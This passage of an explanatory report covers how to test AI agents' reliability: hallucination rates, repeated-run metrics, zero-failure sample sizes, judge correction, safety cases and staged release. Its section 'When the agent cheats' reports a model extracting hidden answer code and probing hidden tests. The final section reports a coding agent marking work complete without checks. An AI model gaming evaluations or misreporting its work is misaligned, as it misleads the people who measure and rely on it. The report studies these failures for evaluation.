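If staff read every report carefully, the single check is safer because it finds one more hazard a day, but reading them all takes more than two full-time people. A manager who can read 60 randomly chosen reports a day would find about two real hazards with one check and almost nine with two. The single check finds more hazards only if staff read more than about 488 of the 517 reports.

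Careless reading could also eliminate the advantage, because the two versions perform equally well if staff wrongly dismiss just one more of the 18 real reports. So the second check is probably the safer choice for most warehouses.

That depends on which hazard the second check rejects. If it tends to reject alarms for people who are far away or half hidden, the extra miss will be the same kind every day, perhaps at the same blind corner. The warehouse can detect this by saving the 400 alarms the check rejects each day and reviewing a sample. About one in 400 should be real. If reviewers find several real ones, or find them all at one camera, the check is doing more damage than expected.

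Neither version can file reports without a person reading them, because 85 per cent would still be false after the second check. A developer who reduces hallucination in the robot truck's model should also remeasure how often it detects people, because a fix that makes the model slower to report a person may also make the truck slower to brake.

### What a certifier can take from these results

A certifier can accept a lower hallucination rate as evidence about the model version, settings and pictures tested. Three groups tested Qwen3-VL-8B on AMBER without any treatment to reduce hallucination, and their results varied widely. Sarker and colleagues found hallucinations in 26.5 per cent of its descriptions, Hu and colleagues in 35.6 per cent, and Li and colleagues in 60.5 per cent. Longer descriptions may explain part of the gap. The rate also depends on how the model picks words. When Hu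 and colleagues changed only that method, InternVL3.5-8B's rate rose from 34.3 to 41.0 per cent.

INFUSE reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucination rate from 26.5 to 13.0 per cent. A vendor who compared the 13.0 with the 60.5 from another group's test would more than double the apparent improvement. The certifier should therefore see results for the agent with and without the remedy on the same clips from the site, using the same prompt, length limit and method of picking words, with recall reported alongside hallucination. The certificate should also fix every setting of the remedy, including any strength α and any cut-off for abstaining.

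None of the studies provides a general upper limit on hallucination. Sarker and colleagues prove a bound only on how much a disturbance of the image can change the probability of a hallucination, so a model that hallucinated a worker in every frame would still satisfy it. Conformal prediction comes closest to what a certifier wants, but its limit holds only while new clips resemble the calibration clips. A certificate that relies on it should name the changes, such as a moved camera or a new type of forklift, after which the site must recalibrate.

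## How many trials show that an agent is reliable

An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten will often fail at least once in a shift. If a robot truck has eight deliveries per shift, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.9, it would complete all eight on about 43% of its shifts (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

### Success once and success every time

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses two measures of repeated runs on a task. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. With a success rate of 0.9 per run, pass@8 is 0.99999999 and pass^8 is 0.43. A high pass@*k* is enough for work that someone can check and repeat, such as writing code. Unsupervised work needs a high pass^*k*, because another attempt can't undo a failure such as a truck hitting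 someone.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^*k* scores. Suppose truck A fails one delivery in ten at random, while truck B always succeeds on nine routes and always fails on the tenth. Both have a success rate of 90 per cent, but pass^8 is 0.43 for truck A and averages 0.9 across truck B's routes. The operator can prevent truck B's failures by taking it off the bad route, but this wouldn't work for truck A, which could fail on any route.

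Real agents succeed consistently on some tasks and inconsistently on others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It completed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. A single run could not have shown which successes the agent would repeat.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible sources of such variation: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in how the agent plans the task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens, and that these early differences lead to different strategies.

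This variation can hide small improvements. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues on 500 programming tasks. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points would take about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If a vendor runs each task once before an update and once after, a rise in success from 90 to 91 per cent is therefore little evidence that the agent improved.

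### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics in four groups, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | What the tester compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
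| Consistency | Outcomes of repeated runs | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Steps taken (one score for the mix of actions, one for their order) | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs |
| | Time and money used | exp(−average of standard deviation / mean) |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions (one score each) | Accuracy after the change / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
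| Predictability | Calibration: stated confidence against actual success | 1 − average gap between the two |
| | Discrimination: confidence in successes against confidence in failures | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score: both of these together | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Rule violations (one score for how rare they are, one for how mild) | 1 − probability of a violation × average severity |

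Outcome consistency is easy to misread because an agent that always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to separate consistency from accuracy, since an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. The score is also too high on average when there are few runs. With *K* runs per task, its expected value is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, where *p* is the agent's success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 after five runs instead of 0.

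Discrimination matters most for an agent that must hand difficult cases to a person. Suppose a camera agent classifies 90 per cent of clips correctly and states a confidence of 0.9 for every clip. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.91, but no confidence cut-off can separate the clips it gets wrong from the rest.

The safety score can be the same for rare severe violations and more frequent minor ones, which would be a serious weakness for the truck. Violations have a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 1 per cent of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters, but the safety score can still hide them because it is an average.

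### What the models scored

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26. It ran each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the group set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in how the model picks words. Outcomes still varied between runs, which the group attributes to causes such as rounding in parallel computation and changing server load.

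Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but some did much worse when given reworded instructions. Newer models estimated their average success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they would fail.

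The results for individual models show why a buyer needs the separate scores. These come from Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
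| Robustness | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, failed four tasks in five and broke a rule in almost two-thirds of them, yet its overall reliability score is 0.70. The score is this high because the model failed consistently and its performance had little room to fall when the instructions were reworded.

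The differences in consistency are also tiny. The published figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five that the paper describes. If each task was run three times, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five, so the highest and lowest scores differ by two tasks.

Neither benchmark involves site cameras or robots, and a language model judged the rule violations. The metrics could still help a warehouse compare two versions of an agent, but they do not show how often either version would miss a hazard.

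In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not transfer directly to agents, because their tasks are open-ended and people disagree about what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more optimistic and consider the established methods usable if engineers define the failure, state the operating envelope and document the evidence. Both positions are reasonable, but a camera agent with one rule and twelve fixed cameras has a much narrower job than a web assistant, so its operator can define a missed hazard and count how many occur.

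### No misses in 299 hazards

Suppose the operator has set a target recall of 0.99, so the agent may miss at most 1 per cent of hazards. Let *q* be the probability that it misses a hazard. If the hazards are independent, the probability that it reports all *n* of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The tester wants an agent that only just falls short of the target to have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect result:

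(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *q*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

For *q* = 0.01, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, or 299 hazards. When *q* is small, the answer is close to 3/*q*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The warehouse has 20 hazards among 10,000 clips a day, so the test would require:

| Recall to show | Hazards with no miss | Days of footage | Clips to search |
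|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 1.5 | 14,500 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 15 | 149,500 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 150 | 1.5 million |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | 1,498 (about 4 years) | 15 million |

Someone has to find these hazards without relying on the agent, because its reports leave out everything it missed. At ten seconds a clip, searching 149,500 clips takes about 415 hours. Reviewers also overlook things, and if they and the agent both fail to see workers half hidden behind racks, those misses are not counted. The site could reduce the problem by collecting data without the cameras, such as from radio tags on forklifts and vests that record when the two come within 2 metres. It could also stage hazards with a dummy.

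The 95 per cent confidence level means that an agent with a recall of 0.99 or lower would get a perfect result in at most 5 per cent of such tests. It does not mean that an agent with a perfect result has a 95 per cent probability of having a recall above 0.99.

Good agents often fail the test too. An agent with a true recall of 0.995 has a 22 per cent chance of reporting all 299 hazards, and one with a true recall of 0.999 has a 74 per cent chance. An agent that is only slightly better than the target will probably fail.

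### New hazards instead of repeats

It's tempting to collect 30 hazards and show each one to the agent ten times. Milletarì and Kundu explain why this falls short. If the tester draws *M* tasks at random and runs each *N* times, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + *s*²/*N*) / *M*.

Here τ² measures how much the success rate differs between tasks, and *s*² is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only *s*²/*N*. The uncertainty about tasks outside the test would remain even if the tester knew the exact success rate on every task in it.

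Suppose the average success rate is 0.9, τ² is 0.04 and *s*² is 0.05. Running 100 clips once each gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, and running each of them ten times reduces it to 2.1. Running 1,000 different clips once each takes the same number of runs but reduces it to 0.95. The formula assumes that the clips represent the job, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

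### After the first miss

If the agent misses one hazard out of 299, the test no longer supports a recall of 0.99. The 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. A tester can allow for misses from the start, but the test has to be longer:

| Misses allowed | Hazards needed for recall 0.99 | Hazards needed for recall 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
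| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

To get these numbers, the tester adds up the probabilities of each number of misses from 0 to the maximum allowed, and finds the smallest *n* for which the total is at most 5 per cent. A good agent is more likely to pass a longer test that allows more misses. With three misses allowed in 773 hazards, an agent with a recall of 0.995 passes about 46 per cent of the time instead of 22.

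The tester must choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for 299 hazards, sees one miss and then extends the test to 473 gives the agent two chances to pass. An agent with a recall of exactly 0.99 would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Fixing the fault and continuing the count is worse, because the earlier hazards tested a different version of the agent.

### Rates too low to test

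By the rule of three, the operator would have to run the robot truck for three years without a contact to show that it touches someone at most once a year. The protective stop beneath its VLA has a stricter target of fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the limit for performance level e. Showing that it meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 68 years with 50 trucks running around the clock.

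Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, one machine would need about 340,000 years of testing without a failure. They also rejected a common workaround, building several versions of the software and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing.

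*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how well a clean record predicts future reliability. If the tester initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* successes the probability of another *n* in a row is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is close to one half when *n* is large. An agent that has reported 299 hazards out of 299 therefore has about an even chance of reporting all of the next 299. Unless the tester has other reasons to trust the system, a clean record supports confidence only over a future period of about the same length.

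*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

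These arguments show that test driving alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. They do not apply to the camera agent's target of 0.99, which a site can test in weeks. For the truck, they are another reason to give the protective stop the strictest target and the VLA a target that trials can demonstrate.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Earlier evidence can shorten the test. Suppose the camera agent's recall is either 0.999 or 0.99, and the tester wants the probability that it is 0.99 to fall below 5 per cent. A tester who starts by treating the two values as equally likely needs the agent to detect 326 hazards without a miss. If good results at a similar warehouse justify starting with a 90 per cent probability that recall is 0.999, 83 hazards are enough.

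The objection is that the result depends mostly on the starting belief. Someone has to justify the 90 per cent, and the vendor has an interest in making it high. Evidence from another warehouse may not apply if that warehouse has brighter lights or wider aisles. Littlewood and Strigini had the same worry about claims of very low failure rates, which would require an extremely strong starting belief. Prior evidence is more useful for modest targets. The certifier should also repeat the calculation with a sceptical starting belief.

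Testers can also concentrate on hard cases. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up a test: run more task cycles, feed the system difficult or corrupted inputs, or worsen its operating conditions, for example with bad weather or tool faults. Suppose 5 per cent of hazards involve half-hidden workers, and the agent misses 15 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. A random sample of 299 hazards would include about 15 half-hidden workers, and the agent would miss about two of them. In a test with 200 half-hidden workers, it would miss about 30, which is enough to study the cause.

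The tester then has to convert the results back to ordinary conditions:

0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.85%

This meets the 1 per cent target, but the result depends on how common the hard cases are. If half-hidden workers make up 10 per cent of hazards, the miss rate is 1.6 per cent. The site still needs a sample of ordinary hazards to estimate how common the hard cases are, and it may also have hard cases that nobody thought to include.

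Simulation can also reduce the number of real trials needed, either by finding the hard cases or through the correction with paired trials described earlier. But that correction made the estimate worse for the robot that rarely failed, so it may not help when failure rates are very low.

### Errors that arrive together

The sample sizes above assume that each hazard is a separate test. If a driver parks a forklift in the same bad spot all morning, ten clips of people squeezing past it are closer to one hazard than to ten. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases as

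*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of clips in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 299 clips in groups of ten and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 54. A perfect result then supports a recall of only about 0.95. The tester should spread the hazards over many days, cameras and drivers, and count each episode once.

Pan and colleagues show the effect in field data on 479 disengagements, in which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode on a California road, recorded from December 2017 to November 2019. If the events were independent, the variance of the monthly counts would be close to their average, after allowing for mileage and trend. For Waymo it was about twice the average, so they multiplied the standard error by √2.03. Waymo's rate had appeared to be falling by about 2 per cent a month, but after the correction this decline was indistinguishable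 from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed real improvement.

The same data show why disengagements should be compared per mile rather than by total. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but only 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58, at about seven times Waymo's rate.

Two layers of protection can also be much less reliable if they tend to fail together. Suppose the truck's VLA steers towards someone in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the protective stop fails in 1 of 10,000. If these failures are independent, there is a collision in 1 of 10 million encounters. Now suppose the stop fails only when thick dust covers the sensors, which happens in 0.1 per cent of encounters, and that each layer then fails one time in ten. The stop's average failure rate is unchanged, but collisions are a hundred times as frequent, at 1 in 100,000 encounters. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this,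 so the tester also has to run both together in dust.

### A new version restarts the count

A count of hazards, like a certificate, applies to only one version of the agent. Pan and colleagues propose that when the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, engineers retest whatever the change affects.

If a site has 20 hazards a day and the vendor updates the model every 30 days, a live trial can test each version on at most 600 hazards. Even if the agent caught all 600, the result would support a recall of only 0.995, and no version would run long enough to show 0.999. The site can also test each new version within hours on its saved, labelled clips, as long as the vendor has not trained the agent on them.

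Conditions in the warehouse also change, even if the software does not. A clean record from summer is weak evidence of how the agent will perform on winter afternoons, when it gets dark before the shift ends. The site can test daylight and darkness separately, but it then needs 299 hazards in each, which doubles the work. If only one hazard in ten happens in the dark, collecting 299 of those takes 150 days.

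### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

When a language model judges the agent's reports, as in FieldWorkArena, its mistakes distort the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for them. Let θ be the true share of right answers. The judge passes right answers with probability *q*₁, its sensitivity, and rejects wrong ones with probability *q*₀, its specificity. The share of answers it passes is then

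*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 98 per cent of right reports and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so *q*₁ = 0.98 and *q*₀ = 0.70. If it passes 52 per cent of an agent's reports, the true share of right reports is (0.52 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.68, or about 32 per cent. Of every 100 reports, the judge passes about 32 right ones and 20 wrong ones. The same judge would underrate an agent whose true share is above about 94 per cent, because it would reject more right reports than it passed wrong ones.

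To estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, people label a calibration set of answers that the judge has also marked. If the 52 per cent comes from 1,000 reports, and the calibration set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95 per cent interval for the true score runs from about 21 to 42 per cent. Most of this uncertainty is about how the judge marks wrong answers. Lee and colleagues therefore first label a pilot set of about ten answers of each kind and use it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, about seven-eighths of the labels should go to wrong answers.

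The correction works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) focuses on the denominator, *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. Dividing by *J* multiplies any error in the measured score by 1/*J*. If a judge passes 80 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, *J* is 0.2, and an error of 2 percentage points becomes 10.

That paper also warns against using one calibration set to compare several models. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the test and calibration sets differ in their share of right answers, but it becomes biased if the judge's error rates change. A judge may be better at spotting one model's clumsy mistakes than another's fluent ones, so each agent needs its own calibration set.

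A judge's mistakes also affect the zero-failure test. If the judge passes 30 per cent of the agent's misses, the tester sees only 70 per cent of them and needs 427 hazards instead of 299 to show a recall of 0.99. If the judge also rejects 2 per cent of correct reports, it would produce about eight false failures in those 427. A person therefore has to check every failure the judge reports and a sample of the successes.

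### When the agent cheats

All these calculations assume that a success means the agent did the task. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a case where this was often untrue. It tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete in half of its attempts (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

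GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
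|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate.

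The camera agent could cheat without intending to deceive. If the test clips with hazards come from a folder called "incidents", or all last ten seconds because someone trimmed them by hand, an agent that can see folder names or clip lengths could get a perfect score without detecting any forklifts. The tester should remove such clues, check a sample of successes to see what the agent relied on, and write down before the test how to count runs in which it used anything but the picture. For a safety claim, such a run should count as a miss, because the clue will not be there the next time a forklift comes too close to someone.

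## From test results to work without a supervisor

If a camera agent passes a test by reporting all 299 hazards, someone still has to explain why the next 299 will resemble those, and what happens if the agent misses one anyway. Engineers write that explanation as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A short safety case has five parts: a claim, an argument for it, the evidence, the assumptions, and the doubt that would defeat the claim if justified. Developers tend to leave out the doubt because their work consists of collecting evidence for the claim.

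### A safety case for the truck

| Part | Robot truck |
|---|---|
| Claim | Inside its operating envelope, the truck endangers someone at most once in a million hours |
| Argument | The VLA rarely steers towards anyone, and when it does, a separate protective stop halts the truck |
| Evidence | Hours of driving without an unsafe command, and tests of the stop with a dummy |
| Assumptions | The VLA and the stop fail independently, the floor is dry, and nobody can step out within the stopping distance |
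| Doubt that would defeat it | Something that makes the VLA steer wrongly also disables the stop |

In this design, the AI model plans and a much simpler device can always stop the machine. The VLA sends a path and a speed to the motors. Meanwhile:

1. A laser scanner measures the distance to everything in front of the truck many times a second.
2. A safety controller checks whether anything is inside the protective field, an area at least as long as the truck's stopping distance.
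3. If something is, or if the scanner's signal disappears, the controller cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes.
4. The truck can move again only when the field is clear.

The VLA has no connection through which it could cancel or delay the stop. The controller only compares the scanner's distance readings with a limit, so the scanner doesn't have to distinguish a person from a pallet. Engineers who had no part in building the VLA can therefore inspect all of the controller's code and test it thoroughly, which nobody can do with the VLA's billions of learned parameters.

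Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends the same separation for software agents, with shutdown controls running where the agent cannot tamper with them. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a related arrangement for coding agents on shared scientific computers. Every job an agent submits carries the identity of the scientist it works for, so the computing centre's ordinary access rules limit the agent as they limit the scientist. The scientist can also require approval for actions that change something. The evidence is a few case studies, which show that the design works but are too few to estimate a failure rate.

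### Ten times too many dangerous events

Suppose the VLA gives one unsafe command in 100 hours, and the stop fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which it has to work. If the failures are independent, the truck has

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁵

dangerous events an hour. The claim allows 10⁻⁶, so this is ten times too many. A truck that runs 16 hours a day would have one such event about every 17 years, but a fleet of 50 would have about three a year.

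The operator can meet the limit by making either layer ten times better. By the rule of three, showing each rate with 95 per cent confidence takes the following amount of testing without a failure:

| What the operator wants to show | Failure-free testing |
|---|---|
| VLA: at most one unsafe command in 100 hours | 300 hours |
| VLA: at most one in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Stop: at most one failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
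| Stop: at most one in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Whole truck: at most one dangerous event in a million hours | 3 million hours |

Ten trucks running 16 hours a day would complete 3,000 hours in 19 days. At three minutes per test, 3,000 demands with a dummy would take 150 hours. Splitting the argument into two layers therefore replaces an impossible test with a few weeks' work. It also lowers the overall confidence slightly, because two limits that each hold with 95 per cent confidence hold together with at least 90 per cent.

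All of this saving depends on the two layers failing independently. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates is weaker here, because the stop uses a different sensor and a different method. But the layers can still share a cause of failure, like the dust in the earlier example. Suppose a badly stacked load hangs over the front of the truck and blocks both the camera and the scanner, and this accounts for only 1 in 200 unsafe commands. The rate becomes

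0.01 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵,

six times the earlier figure. Better electronics in the stop would hardly reduce it. Engineers therefore have to look for everything the layers have in common, such as a power supply, a mounting bracket or a technician who services both on the same day, and test the two together with that thing broken.

The one failure in 1,000 demands also has to include cases where the stop works perfectly but too late. The performance levels used in functional safety count only faults in the stop's own parts, so they leave out cases where a person steps out from behind a rack right in front of the truck. If the stop takes 0.3 seconds to react and the truck then slows by 1 metre per second every second, a truck travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs about 1.6 metres to stop, 0.45 while the stop reacts and 1.125 while the truck brakes. At 1 metre per second,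 it needs 0.8 metres. Slowing down at blind corners may therefore improve safety more than a better scanner would.

### A missed hazard leaves nothing to stop

The protective stop works because an unsafe command moves the truck towards something the scanner can measure, and because a stationary truck is nearly always safer than a moving one. When the camera agent fails to detect a near miss, it produces no output for a second device to check. A second device could block the agent's false reports, but to catch a missed hazard it would have to detect the hazard independently.

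Other sensors can sometimes do that, such as the radio tags on forklifts and vests suggested earlier for testing. If the agent reports 90 per cent of near misses and the tags record 90 per cent of the ones it misses, the site has a record of 99 in 100. With 20 near misses a day, the number that go unrecorded falls from two a day to one every five days. That gives a safety case like this:

| Part | Camera agent |
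|---|---|
| Claim | The agent and the tags together record at least 99 in 100 forklift near misses, and at most 20 false reports a day reach the manager |
| Argument | The agent finds nine in ten, the tags find nine in ten of the rest, and existing precautions protect people from the hazards that both miss |
| Evidence | 29 hazards without a miss, about 1,500 harmless clips without a false report, and 29 staged near misses that the agent missed and the tags recorded |
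| Assumptions | Everyone wears a working tag, nobody has moved a camera, and the test hazards resemble ordinary ones |
| Doubt that would defeat it | Steel racks hide people from the camera and also block the radio signal |

The doubt is serious because the agent probably misses people half hidden by racks most often. The site can test this by staging near misses with a tagged dummy behind each rack. The tags will also flag a driver climbing down from a forklift, so someone has to review the clips that only the tags flagged before counting them as near misses.

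Human review of a random sample finds few missed hazards. On an ordinary day, the agent with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate leaves 9,483 clips unreported, two of which show a hazard. A reviewer who checks 100 of them at random each day would find a missed hazard about every 47 days. The reviewer would find far more by checking clips in which a simple detector or the tags have placed a person near a forklift. If that selects 200 unreported clips a day, including on average 1.6 of the two misses, a reviewer spending ten seconds on each would need 33 minutes a day. A small random sample is still worth keeping, because it is the only way to find hazards that the selection leaves out.

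The cheapest protection is to keep the precautions the site already has, such as marked walkways, mirrors, forklift speed limits and the manager's rounds. In the mine trial, the manual watch caught seven violations that the agent missed. But keeping every precaution reduces the saving that made the agent attractive. A site can compromise by dropping one precaution at a time, starting with those that found nothing the agent and the tags had missed.

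### Four stages of release

In May 2026, AI safety discussions in Singapore between researchers, AI developers and government institutes led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, validated deployment, is that tests and release criteria should match the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. The operator decides how much autonomy to grant and when to extend or reduce it. Outside evaluators check the agent in realistic conditions, and everyone treats approval as something to reassess for as long as the agent runs.

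The principles are sensible, but they contain no pass marks, and the evidence behind them is uneven. A site has to supply its own figures. The following ones are illustrative and use the two safety cases. For the camera agent:

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation: nobody acts on the reports | 29 hazards without a miss and about 1,500 harmless clips without a false report | Any failure beyond the number allowed beforehand, after which the developer fixes the agent and the count restarts |
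| Approval: the manager confirms each report | Two months in which at least half the reports are real, and the manager catches nine in ten planted errors | Mostly false reports for two weeks running |
| Sampled review: the agent files reports directly, and a person checks one in ten and every clip that only the tags flagged | 299 near misses in fully searched footage, each recorded by the agent or the tags | 25 misses in a week |
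| Unsupervised work: software monitors the agent and nobody reviews its work routinely | Repeated tests with staged near misses | Any serious near miss that both the agent and the tags missed, or the limits above |

For the truck:

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation: a person drives, and the VLA computes commands that nobody carries out | 300 hours without an unsafe command | Any unsafe command, which engineers then reproduce in the simulator |
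| Approval: an attendant approves each route and walks alongside with a stop button | 300 hours of the VLA's own driving without an unsafe command, and 3,000 tests of the protective stop without a failure | The attendant has to press the button to prevent a contact |
| Sampled review: the truck drives alone, and a person reviews every hard stop and some ordinary journeys | 3,000 hours without an unsafe command | Any unsafe command |
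| Unsupervised work: nobody reviews journeys routinely | A test of the stop with a dummy at the start of every shift | Any contact or failed test, after which the truck stays parked until engineers find the cause |

The third stage already counts as unsupervised operation, so a company that wants to remove the inspector does so at the end of stage two and needs most of its evidence by then.

Shadow operation is cheap and can reveal serious faults. The Vietnamese bank whose agent missed two matches with a sanctions list found the fault this way, before anyone relied on the agent. Shadow operation shows less about the truck, because each new picture follows from the person's driving and the VLA never has to recover from its own mistakes. Its 300 hours therefore have to start again in stage two.

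Returning an agent to an earlier stage also has different effects for the two machines. The truck is about as safe as it was before once an attendant is beside it again. Returning the camera agent to the approval stage restores a check on false reports but does not catch hazards the agent misses, so the site also has to bring back its manual watch.

The limits should allow for chance. Suppose the tags and reviewers reveal an average of two misses a day. A rule that sends the agent back after five misses in one day would be triggered by chance about once every 19 days, and staff would soon ignore it. With a limit of 25 misses in a week, this would happen about once in four years. If the agent's miss rate doubled, the agent would reach that limit within the first week about three times in four. A single near miss that almost killed someone should be enough to send the agent back.

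Making the return to supervision automatic also helps, because a manager who has promised the savings to head office may otherwise delay it. Amazon Web Services recommends that software agents start with mandatory human oversight and that the system automatically reduce their autonomy when it detects a security event.

### Evidence gates for coding agents

The most detailed proposal for earning and losing autonomy comes from software development. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, define five levels for coding agents, each with evidence the agent must produce first:

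| Level | The agent may | The person | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Applies every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files | Approves the edits | A record of which edits actually succeeded |
| L2 | Hand back work without approval of each step | Reviews only unproven or disputed claims | A proof or a warning flag for every claim that work is complete |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Audits a sample | At least 95 per cent of completion claims proven |
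| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Sets the policy and reviews audits | Signed records of where each change came from, and tests with known right answers |

Each level an agent holds applies to only one class of task. The agent loses the level automatically if a new version does worse on old tasks, or if its results in use fall below the threshold.

Khan and K S of Intel measured how far present agents are from these gates. They analysed 45 working sessions by one developer using one coding product between April and October 2026. The agent ran no check after its last edit in an estimated 23.4 per cent of the exchanges that changed code (95 per cent interval 17.1 to 35.7). Of 322 items that the agent ticked off as complete after editing, only 136 (42.2 per cent) had a check between the edit and the tick. The target for level L3 is 95 per cent.

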